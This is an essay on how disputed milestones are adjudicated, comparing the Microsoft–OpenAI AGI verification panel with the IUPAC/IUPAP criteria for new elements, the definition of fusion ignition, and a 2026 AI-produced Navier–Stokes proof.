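# How disputed scientific and technological milestones are judged, and what an AGI panel can learn from them

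## AGI claims and the lack of a judge

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system whose abilities are roughly as broad as a person's, as opposed to a program that does one thing well. Definitions differ, and the one with the most money depending on it comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

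A company that announces it has built AGI is the claimant in a milestone claim, a public statement that a recognised threshold in science or technology has been crossed. Some fields have an arbiter for such claims, a body whose rulings people in the field generally accept. AI has none, so when executives of OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia said in September 2026 that AGI was here, nobody had the authority to settle whether they were right.

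AGI claims are hard to judge partly because no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, which is the starting point of the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, reviewed proposals going back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. One of the recent proposals is a list of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

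Judges regularly rule on standards as vague as "reasonable", and their decisions stick because judges have the authority to make them. For AGI, there is neither a standard nor an authority to apply it, and the one serious attempt to supply an authority came out of a commercial contract.

### The clause and its panel

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, until then a pure non-profit, in return for access to its technology. OpenAI insisted on an exception that would return the exclusive rights to it once it achieved AGI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, this was probably an easy concession for Microsoft at the time. AGI seemed far off, and $1 billion was small compared with the sums that followed.

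The contract stayed private for years, until it became an exhibit in the spring of 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that the 36-page agreement contained the charter's definition almost word for word, but in the singular, as "a highly autonomous system".

The wording is fine for a mission statement, but it is vague for a trigger that transfers valuable rights. It is unclear whether the system has to outperform the average worker or the best one, and whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages. Reuters also asked whether anyone can measure performance at economically valuable work before the system is doing that work in the economy. Law or caution might keep a very capable system out of many jobs for years.

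The two companies seem to have noticed, because a later agreement used profit as a measure. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which covers the same report, the profit requirement was added to the old definition. The systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to generate the $100 billion.

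Accountants have long practice at checking profits, which is an advantage of a profit threshold. The reported wording loses much of that advantage because it depends on the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone would have had to judge a forecast. Profit is also a strange proxy for intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising around a fairly ordinary chatbot, while a system that could do any job might earn very little if its makers gave it away or a regulator kept it off the market. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit before 2029, so in practice the definition pushed AGI, in the contractual sense, well into the future.

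Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, Fortune (2025) reported, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI prematurely. Microsoft could worry about this without suspecting bad faith, because OpenAI was judging its own claim under a loose definition and stood to gain a great deal from saying it had succeeded.

The companies changed this in a new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an "independent expert panel" would from then on verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. The announcement described no other steps in the procedure. Several things depended on the outcome.

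- OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft, about 20 percent of its revenue by Reuters' account, would run until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came sooner.
- Microsoft's exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, would last "until" AGI. The announcement did not specify whether that meant the declaration or the verification.

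Microsoft's rights to the models and products now ran through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and covered models built after AGI, so a positive verdict would no longer have cut Microsoft off from the technology. It would still have changed who received a very large amount of money. OpenAI stood to gain from an early yes, and Microsoft from a no or a long deliberation.

Microsoft and OpenAI had plainly opposed interests, so the details of the panel probably mattered a great deal, but none of them ever became public. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out at the time that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. They also did not say how many members it would have, who would appoint and pay them, how long they could take, or whether they could examine a model directly or would have to rely on OpenAI's own results.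 Nor did they say what would happen after a refusal, including whether OpenAI could declare AGI again the next month. Without these details, it is hard to assess whether the panel would be independent.

The heads of the two companies did not share a definition either, as a joint podcast by Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, showed. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months earlier, according to The Decoder. Nadella had dismissed talk of AGI milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed watching for 10 percent growth in the world economy. Under that test, the panel would have had to wait for official economic statistics.

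Reuters compared the clause with contracts in two other industries that had dealt with the same problem. Investors in catastrophe bonds take on the risk of a hurricane or flood in exchange for payments. An early, opaque agreement led to a five-year legal fight over a 2008 storm, and later bonds rely more on triggers such as the wind speed at a named place. In takeovers of drug companies, the buyer often owes a further payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. A wind-speed trigger leaves almost nothing to judge, while the drug contract leaves the judgement to an existing agency that neither party controls. OpenAI and Microsoft had no such measurement or agency to rely on, so they had to set up their own judge.

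### How the panel lost its role

There is no public sign that the panel ever ruled on anything. Late in 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed, but neither company seems to have treated this as a declaration under the contract. In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, the companies said that their revenue share, the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they did not include the definition (OpenAI, 2026). Only the 2019 wording has been made public in full, so it is unclear whether the definition still included the $100 billion condition.

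On the day of that statement, OpenAI announced a $50 billion investment by Amazon that also involved a hidden milestone. Amazon would pay $15 billion at once. According to GeekWire, it could be obliged to pay the other $35 billion if OpenAI either listed on the stock market or met a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition was blacked out in the public filing. The Verge and others guessed that this event was AGI. Altman suggested otherwise, telling CNBC that OpenAI was not doing new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", though strictly this does not rule out a deal that pays out at AGI. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon had paid the whole sum by the end of July 2026, while OpenAI was still unlisted, and gave no reason. The payment does not show that anyone secretly judged AGI to have been reached, because Amazon was free to pay early.

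On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that the revenue share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. GeekWire reported that The Information put the cap at $38 billion. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 but lost its exclusivity.

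The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, so their removal from the agreement is an inference, though a strong one. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read the new terms the same way for an analyst firm that follows Microsoft. Once the payments had a fixed end and the exclusivity was gone, almost nothing depended on a verdict about AGI. One exception may be Microsoft's right to the confidential research methods, which the companies did not address and which was due to lapse after 2030 anyway.

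So the two companies with the most to gain from an answer avoided needing one by replacing an undefined event with a date and a sum of money. The catastrophe bond industry would have advised roughly the same. This was sensible for them, but it left everyone else still without a judge. The panel probably wouldn't have filled that gap anyway, because its ruling would have bound only the two companies, and an arbiter in the full sense needs acceptance from people who never signed anything.

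### What an arbiter has to decide

"Is it AGI?" sounds like a single question. An arbiter may in fact face four, and they call for different kinds of knowledge.

Whether a claimed achievement happened is a matter of fact. When a company reports that its system did a certain piece of work, someone has to establish that the system did it under the stated conditions and without unreported help. People who disagree completely about the meaning of intelligence can still agree on the answer.

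People can agree on the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it meets the definition of AGI. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes two researchers who disagree in this way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things, even if they do some of them badly. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks that today's systems don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn what it knows. Further experiments on the models would not settle this disagreement, because the two researchers have different criteria for AGI.

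Who reached AGI first did not matter to the Microsoft contract, which concerned only OpenAI's own systems. It matters a great deal when the reward is credit, and two claimants may both have reached the milestone.

The most expensive question for an AGI clause may be when AGI was reached. A system might first show the ability in the laboratory in January, the company might declare it in June, and a panel might confirm it the following spring. Under the terms of October 2025, the revenue share would have stopped only when the panel confirmed it, so each month of deliberation would have cost OpenAI a fifth of that month's revenue. A loose definition makes the range of possible dates much wider. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford were already writing in 2023 that AGI had arrived.

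### Three claims from other fields

Other sciences have faced these questions for longer, and the most formal process is the one for recognising new chemical elements. A laboratory claims to have made a few atoms of a new element, which usually decay within seconds or less. Two international unions, IUPAC for chemistry and IUPAP for physics, jointly decide whether to recognise the discovery. They appoint a group of experts, the Joint Working Party, to weigh particular claims against written criteria. Recognition gives the element a place in the periodic table and its discoverers the right to propose a name, and laboratories in the Soviet Union, the United States and Germany fought over both for decades. Credit can depend on who was first, as in 2015, when the unions credited element 113 to a Japanese team rather than to a Russian–American collaboration that had also claimed it.

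In mathematics the claim is a proof. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems. One of them concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI disclosed a proof in September 2026. According to the AGI Society, an internal model produced the proof, and the company's public model GPT-6 Astra then helped put it into a form that a computer can check. The institute decides whether to award the prize, but its rules require it to wait after publication and consider the judgement of mathematicians at large. Nobody has yet settled how rules written for human authors apply to a proof produced by an AI model, so it is unclear who, if anyone, will get the money and the credit.

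The third case had no prize and no committee to judge it. In October 2019 Google announced that its quantum processor had reached quantum supremacy, which means doing a task that no classical computer can do in a reasonable time. Google estimated that the processor had done in a few minutes what would take the best supercomputer thousands of years. Google's scientific reputation was at stake, and so was the confidence of the field's funders. Rivals at IBM disputed the estimate immediately, and over the following years other groups tried to do the same calculation on classical computers. Of the three cases, this one most resembles the current situation with AGI, in which a company makes the claim, competitors criticize it and no one has the authority to settle the dispute.

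The cases differ, but they share parts that can be compared. A *criterion* states the condition a claim must meet to count. Somebody has to choose the *judges*. The claimant presents *evidence*, and others get a chance to *challenge* it. Often there is a *waiting* period so that errors have time to surface. The process ends with a *verdict*, which may be upheld or overturned if others object. The quantum case lacked some of these parts, and the claim was judged almost entirely through challenges to the evidence.

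The Microsoft–OpenAI panel looks weak by this measure. The public learned its criterion, at least the 2019 version, only through a lawsuit, after the panel had lost its purpose. The consequences of a verdict were set out in some detail, including the revenue share, but the method for reaching one was not.

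## How the test for a new chemical element was written

Until 1991, chemistry had no written criterion for a new element either. A laboratory published its evidence, and other scientists came to accept the claim or they didn't. This broke down over the elements beyond fermium (element 100). According to Chemistry World's *Why the rules are changing in the search for superheavies*, laboratories published contradictory claims to elements 101 to 109 between 1955 and 1984. Most of the claims came from Berkeley in California and Dubna, north of Moscow. After 1976, GSI, a new laboratory in Darmstadt, West Germany, also made claims. The disputes became known as the "transfermium wars".

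*Recent developments concerning the discovery of elements 101-111* (Greenwood, 1997) describes a bitter Cold War dispute involving personal, institutional and national pride. Greenwood, a chemist who helped judge the claims, granted that who finds an element makes little difference to science, though it matters greatly to people who have spent most of their careers looking for one.

In 1974 the two unions, IUPAC and IUPAP, first tried to settle who had discovered elements 104 and 105. They appointed three American experts, three Soviet experts and three from other countries to consider the question and to persuade Berkeley and Dubna to repeat the experiments in front of each other's representatives. The experts exchanged some letters but never met as a group or issued a report. Greenwood attributed this partly to the committee's composition.

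In September 1985 the physics union's executive council proposed starting again with a new body, the Transfermium Working Group. Its nine members came from countries with no laboratory in the dispute. Under its terms of reference, the group had to establish what evidence a discovery requires before it could decide who had discovered which elements.

This order probably mattered a good deal. A laboratory asked who discovered element 104 will defend its own claim, but it may give a disinterested answer if asked whether a half-life proves anything about an atomic number. The unions also told the group to work with the laboratories towards criteria "that will command general assent", so it met in Darmstadt, Berkeley and Dubna and spent about half its time there with the local scientists. All three laboratories formally accepted the criteria, according to Greenwood, but they were less willing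 to accept the verdicts that followed.

In practice the two phases overlapped. *Criteria that must be satisfied for the discovery of a new chemical element* (Wapstra, 1991), the group's report on its first phase, explained that the members could not judge a criterion without trying it on real examples. They therefore ran "shadow" exercises, as far as possible on cases with no dispute over priority. Often these were cases in which researchers had later found that they had misidentified a nucleus, a mistake that a sound criterion should have caught. The group also foresaw a problem in the second phase, because standards had tightened since the 1960s and the members thought it unfair to hold old experiments to new standards without regard for the circumstances of the time.

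### Recognising an element from a few atoms

An atom's atomic number, the number of protons in its nucleus, determines which element it is. Every atom with 79 protons is gold. To make a new element, physicists have to get more protons into one nucleus than anyone has before, which they do by fusing two smaller nuclei. In November 1994 the Darmstadt team fired nickel nuclei, with 28 protons each, at a target of lead, with 82. Very rarely, a nickel nucleus and a lead nucleus fused into one with 110 protons, which emitted a neutron and held together. According to Greenwood, the team detected one such atom on 9 November and three more over the next eight days. Their half-life was about 170 microseconds.

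The new atom leaves the target among an enormous number of other particles, so it must next be separated from them. At Darmstadt, a filter made of electric and magnetic fields held back the beam and most of the unwanted reaction products. The particles that got through lodged in a silicon detector, which recorded where and when each one landed.

Physicists usually identify a single atom of a new element by watching it decay. Many very heavy nuclei emit an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons, so each such decay lowers the atomic number by two. The first atom of element 110 emitted four alpha particles in a row, turning into element 108, then 106, 104 and finally 102. Physicists already knew how the nuclei near the end of the chain decay, including their decay energies and typical delays. Once they recognised those nuclei, they could count back up, two protons at a time,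 to 110. Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues (2020), in *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Report)*, call the known nuclei at the end of a chain "anchor" nuclei.

The counting fails when a decay chain ends before it reaches a known nucleus. This happened in the discovery experiments for elements 114 to 118, where the nuclei at the end of the chains split in two. Adding up the protons in the beam and target nuclei doesn't establish which element was made either, because a hot, newly fused nucleus may lose protons as well as neutrons. To resolve this, researchers compared results from two separators that let the products of proton loss through in different proportions, until two of the chains were identified securely enough to serve as reference points themselves.

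One atom from this period shows that a laboratory can make a new element without having discovered it. In late 1998 the Dubna laboratory recorded a decay chain and tentatively assigned it to element 114. With better data available by 2016, physicists suggested that the chain may have included a decay of element 113, years before anyone could establish that element. Hofmann and colleagues still thought it right that the chain had earned no credit for either element, because nobody could have shown at the time which one it was.

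### The 1991 definition

Under the working group's definition, discovering an element means showing by experiment, "beyond reasonable doubt", that a nuclide with a previously unidentified atomic number exists and lasts at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A nuclide is a type of nucleus with a given number of protons and neutrons.

The minimum lifetime, a hundredth of a trillionth of a second, is the group's estimate of how long a nucleus needs to acquire its outer electrons. These electrons determine an element's chemical properties, and the group doubted that it made sense to speak of an element without them. Hofmann and colleagues later pointed out that the limit also excludes the short-lived intermediate states formed during a nuclear reaction.

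So even the definition of an element contains a convention, the minimum lifetime, and the group could have picked a somewhat different figure. This would have made no difference in the usual type of experiment, because a new nucleus takes about a microsecond to fly through the separator, a hundred million times the required minimum. Any nucleus that reaches the detector has therefore already met the lifetime requirement.

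The group also listed what a discoverer does not have to show. A claimant doesn't need to establish the exact atomic number, only that it differs from every number seen before. The mass number, which is the total of protons and neutrons, can also be unknown, and getting it wrong doesn't necessarily invalidate the claim. Physical evidence is enough without chemical evidence. One atom can be enough, and Greenwood called the Darmstadt experiment that found element 109 in a single atom "astonishingly virtuoso". Hofmann and colleagues added the sensible restriction that nobody should name an element until its atomic number is known.

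Nearly all the difficulty in applying the test lies in the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", which the group conceded was vague. It knew of reports that experts hadn't doubted at first but that turned out to be wrong, and of a case in which doubts that had seemed reasonable turned out to rest on an accident. It couldn't put a number on the certainty that a combination of measurements provides, and concluded that the only realistic way to decide was to have informed, neutral physicists and chemists study the material.

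Wapstra lists about twenty properties that experimenters measure and marks what each can show. Some only characterise a sample, which means that they help experimenters recognise the same thing again. Others can be used to assign its atomic number. A half-life nearly always only characterises the sample, because theory cannot predict half-lives accurately enough for experimenters to infer the atomic number from them. A decay chain that leads to a well-known nucleus can be excellent evidence of the atomic number, but only the characteristic X-ray spectrum, in which the energies of the rays depend on the number of protons, clearly suffices on its own.

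The unions had asked for criteria that "must be satisfied", but the group declined to write them as strict requirements. It thought a fixed list would put research in a "strait jacket", because different cases call for different combinations of evidence. It admitted that its report no longer matched its title.

The group extended this reasoning to the question of who came first. Suppose one team publishes suggestive evidence, a second then publishes a complete proof, and a third later publishes evidence that is incomplete by itself but settles the matter when combined with the first team's. It is unclear who discovered the element. The group therefore drew up a *discovery profile*, an account of the steps by which scientists became certain and the relative importance of each. For element 103, Berkeley took an important step in 1961, Dubna came close to certainty with papers in 1965, 1968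 and 1971, and Berkeley removed the remaining doubt in 1971. The group concluded that confidence had built up over a decade and that both laboratories deserved credit. It expected some people to call this shirking, and replied that naming a single winner would often be "an absolute injustice".

### Criteria for experiments not yet done

The 1991 criteria were used to judge claims to elements 110 to 118, the last of which completed the seventh row of the periodic table. In 2016 the presidents of the two unions decided to revise the criteria while no new claim was pending. Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues (2018) published the draft revision as *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Provisional Report)*. The unions took comments until the end of March 2019, and the final version appeared in August 2020.

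The new working group had to write criteria for experiments that nobody had done yet, whereas the first had drawn its criteria from experiments that laboratories had already done and were disputing. It is easier to be fair about element 119 before anyone has made it, so scientists from the competing laboratories could take part this time, although the rules bar a claimant's staff from judging an actual claim.

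The authors expected that experiments with the beams and targets likely to be available could produce up to eight isotopes of element 119 and six of element 120. They set out the decay chain that each isotope should follow. Most of these chains begin with one to three unknown decays and then join a chain that physicists already know. For two isotopes of element 119, every nucleus in the chain would be new. A laboratory can therefore tell before an experiment which results would be easy to prove and which would need additional evidence. A single chain is enough proof if it leads to safely identified nuclei and the data leave no doubt.

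Hofmann and colleagues kept the 1991 criteria but changed how much weight each carries, because experimenters who once had hundreds of atoms now have a handful. Like the earlier group, they refused to write a checklist. They thought adding up the criteria a claim meets would be misleading, because the weight of each depends on the uncertainty of the measurement and the number of events behind it. A nucleus that lands in the detector and simply splits in two is weak evidence. Chemistry alone can't identify an element beyond 118, because nobody knows how such an element would behave chemically. They gave only general guidance for unforeseen cases, such as nuclei with exotic shapes, and expected that an ad hoc panel would have to decide them.

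The 2020 group wrote that the main task of a future Joint Working Party is to establish a discovery profile. The term's meaning had shifted a little since 1991, when the first group used profiles largely to divide credit fairly. The 2020 group expected a profile to identify a single discoverer in most cases. It gave much weight to timing and dated a discovery to the day a team submits its paper. To show why being first matters, it recounted Amundsen and Scott's race to the South Pole. Teams could still share a discovery if they published equivalent results simultaneously.

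No panel seems to have used the revised criteria yet. *Beyond oganesson* (Hunt, 2026) reported that the periodic table still ended at element 118 in May 2026, with the Japanese laboratory RIKEN apparently best placed to find the next element. The criteria rest on forecasts that are well grounded in physics but could still be wrong.

### Fusion ignition and the single number

Weighing evidence takes experts, time and a good deal of trust. A numerical threshold can seem simpler, and fusion research had one. The National Ignition Facility, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams at a target a few millimetres across to make hydrogen nuclei fuse. In 1997, the year construction began, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the project and defined ignition simply, as fusion reactions releasing more energy than the laser delivers to the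 target.

According to Physics Today, the National Ignition Facility opened for experiments in 2009 and missed its original 2012 target date for ignition. It achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a ratio of about 1.5 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). The next April, Herrmann (2023) presented the result to the Academy in *Achieving Fusion Ignition on the National Ignition Facility*, noting that the Academy had set the threshold in 1997.

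The criterion was 25 years old by then, the claimant hadn't written it, and anyone who accepted the two measurements could do the division. There was no need for a discovery profile. OpenAI and Microsoft presumably wanted a similar test when they put a profit figure into their contract.

But someone had to choose which energies to compare. According to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the laser's capacitor banks take in 300 to 400 megajoules of electricity, so the fusion energy of December 2022 was about 1 percent of the electricity used. If the committee had counted electricity as the input, the same shot would have failed by a factor of around a hundred. The definition suited a physics experiment, but a reader who took "ignition" to mean that a power station was near would have been badly misled. Kritcher (2023), who presented the result for the laboratory's team, noted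 that there was a long way to go.

Many physicists use a rival definition of ignition, under which the fusion reactions must heat the fuel faster than it loses energy. This condition goes back to work by John Lawson in 1957. An earlier shot, on 8 August 2021, released more than 1.3 megajoules, and Padilla (2022) reported it as "scientific ignition", although the fusion energy was still less than the laser had delivered. For sixteen months, the facility had met this definition but not the Academy's. The disagreement did little harm because the December shot met both, and the government department that paid for the facility had adopted the Academy's version.

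### What an AGI panel could fix in advance

Few things in science are easier to write a criterion for than a chemical element. Elements are what philosophers call natural kinds, groupings that exist whether or not anyone has named them, and each is defined by the number of protons in its nucleus, which is always a whole number. People can disagree about whether a laboratory has shown that it made element 119 while still agreeing that the element is defined by having 119 protons.

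General intelligence has no such property; it comes in degrees along several dimensions. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compared five families of AGI definitions by applying each to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance could support the claim. Those based on a full profile of mental abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones selected and scored the definitions alone and relied on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may not hold for the systems of late 2026. The conclusion that the definitions measure different things, as the two definitions of ignition did, is more durable.

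A panel can still choose one definition and make it precise before a claim arrives. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the simplest recent attempt, defines AGI as matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and counts a score of 100 percent as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

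This looks like the ignition threshold, a single number that anyone can compare with a result. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average can hide the complete absence of one ability, particularly long-term memory, if the system is strong in others. The objection doesn't apply to the threshold itself, since a system can only average 100 percent by getting full marks in every ability, but it does apply to any lower threshold. A panel that settled for 90 percent, perhaps to allow for measurement error, could certify a system that remembers nothing from one day to the next.

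Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, come closer to the chemists' approach. They also name ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, but they keep the results separate, as a "cognitive profile". Unlike a discovery profile, which weighs the evidence for a claim, a cognitive profile shows where a system is strong or weak compared with people. The authors specify much of what a panel would need to settle beforehand:

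- The comparison group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
- People and systems do the same tasks under the same conditions, including access to the same tools.
- The tasks stay private, so that a developer cannot train a system on them, and an independent third party audits both tasks and results.
- Only what the system accomplishes counts, whatever mechanism it uses. The chemists were similarly open about methods.

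A modern AI product consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model the test questions, tools and memory. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, and admit that the same model will then look more or less intelligent depending on its harness. If a test is supposed to measure memory for historical events but the system can search the internet, it measures how well the system searches instead. A panel would have to specify the permitted harness for each task, much as the Academy's committee had to specify where it would measure the energy going in.

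They don't set a threshold above which a system is AGI. They describe one system that beats the human median on all ten faculties and another that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, but they call neither of them AGI. They come closest with a negative test, under which a system that lags behind people in any faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence.

The working group's shadow exercises suggest checking such a line before using it by trying it on cases where the answer isn't in dispute. Old models such as GPT-4 should fail, and people should presumably pass. But if the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would meet the median rule by scoring above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but it must be well under half. Most educated adults would therefore fail a test of whether a machine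 is as general as an educated adult. A panel might have good reasons to set the bar this high anyway, but it should do so knowingly.

Fixing all these details would make the verdict predictable, though many people might still reject the definition behind it. The chemists' definition also had a boundary set by convention, but no atom that reached their detectors came near it. The AI systems in dispute will probably fall close to any line a panel draws, so moving the line slightly could change the verdict. It therefore matters who may move it, and Aguilera Briones would have this stated openly in any proposed definition. Burnell and colleagues expect to revise their list of faculties as AI systems develop abilities that people lack. The unions made their revision while nobody was claiming element 119. An AGI panel is unlikely to find such a gap, because AI companies release new models every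 few months. It would have to settle for fixing and dating a version of its criterion before seeing the next model's results.

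## The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026 and the wording of the problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute set its criterion for the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000. The wording is exact enough for a computer to check a proof against it, and OpenAI's proof of September 2026 was the first to satisfy it. But many specialists think the question they cared about is still open.

### Four ways to settle the problem

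The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. The main one describes how the velocity u at each point changes over time:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. On the right, ν∆u is the friction within the fluid, which depends on the viscosity ν. The term −∇p is the force from differences in pressure, and f is any outside force, such as gravity. A second equation, div u = 0, means that the fluid can't be compressed.

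If a fluid's motion starts out smooth, with no jumps or kinks at any level of detail, friction tends to keep it smooth. For about ninety years, though, nobody could prove that it always does. The motion might instead "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so at a blowup the equations would no longer describe the fluid. This would have little practical effect. Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, reassured readers that planes would not fall out of the sky, because engineers don't use the equations in situations where they fail.

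Charles Fefferman, a mathematician at Princeton, wrote the official description of the problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, in 2000. He asked for a proof of any one of four statements, to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
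| B | Repeating, like a tiled pattern | None | The same |
| C | Infinite | Any smooth force that fades quickly | For some smooth start and some force, no smooth flow of bounded energy lasts forever |
| D | Repeating | Any smooth force that fades quickly | For some smooth start and some force, no smooth repeating flow lasts forever |

The leeway helps solvers in both directions, because a proof that fluids stay smooth can ignore outside forces, and a proof that smoothness breaks down can include one.

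It also means that A and C could both be true. A fluid might always stay smooth when left alone and still blow up under the right force. One team could then prove A and another prove C, and both would meet the criterion for the same prize even though their conclusions seem to conflict.

### Using a force to cause a blowup

According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts wrote the problem without the force because they assumed that it didn't affect whether a blowup could happen. Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa built their approach on the force.

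Because the problem allows a force f, a solver can put any flow into the equation, including one that blows up, and define f as whatever is left over. The equation then holds automatically. The problem is still difficult because, as OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains, f has to stay smooth while the flow blows up. Acceleration, friction and pressure can each become infinite, but they have to cancel so precisely that their sum and all its derivatives stay finite.

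Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa approached this. They constructed an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow with a smooth force, and combined them in an "infinite cascade" that blows up. Although each layer's force was smooth, the infinite sum of these forces was rough. By 2023 they had a blowup with a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

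With Fan Zheng, they later extended the method to a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened friction. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes the force in that result as, roughly speaking, smooth enough to differentiate once in space. The Clay problem requires a force that can be differentiated any number of times.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, took up this programme with the help of language models from several companies. In August 2026 they obtained a blowup of the Euler equations with a fully smooth force. They announced the result just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about twelve hours later.

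### OpenAI's proof

OpenAI started work on 1 September, according to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company set groups of AI agents to work on every open Millennium problem. The agents ran on an unreleased model and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others.

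The agents also tried some supposedly easier problems. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours and found a blowup of the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler result. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in the formal language Lean and check it. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, put the computing cost at several million dollars.

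The resulting 166-page paper proves that for any viscosity, a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed by time t = 1, while the fluid's kinetic energy stays bounded. The force acts only within a limited region and for a limited time. This establishes statement C. Because everything happens in a limited region, the construction can be repeated across space to establish D.

The flow is a vortex that shrinks to a point. Fluid spirals inward, speeds up and escapes along the axis. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the radius of the core shrinks like √τ and its height slightly more slowly, like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The top speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). The core's volume shrinks faster than the square of its speed grows, so its kinetic energy falls to zero, like τ^(1/2 − 3h), even as the speed becomes infinite.

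The difficult region is a ring around the core, where the vortex meets the slower fluid outside. Holding the flow together there would take an infinite force. The proof avoids this by adding ever finer pulses of motion in the ring. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, which then grows by taking energy from the vortex. The pulses' momentum cancels the infinite part of the required force. The outside force is artificial mainly because its pattern and timing have to be exactly right.

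### Whether the proof solved the right problem

The argument that OpenAI solved the problem is that Statement C allows a smooth force, the proof supplies one, and Lean confirms that the steps are valid. Fefferman, who wrote the statement, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled". Córdoba also argues that the force is realistic because every fluid we know of is under some outside force.

The critics accept the proof but doubt its importance. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considers the Clay problem settled but told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved". Howlett's Scientific American article of 21 September, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, describes the force as a loophole. Most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can break down through its own motion. Fefferman made a similar point about walls to Quanta Magazine. He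 said mathematicians prefer to study a fluid without walls because a blowup beside a wall may be due to the wall, but without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". The same reasoning seems to count against an outside force.

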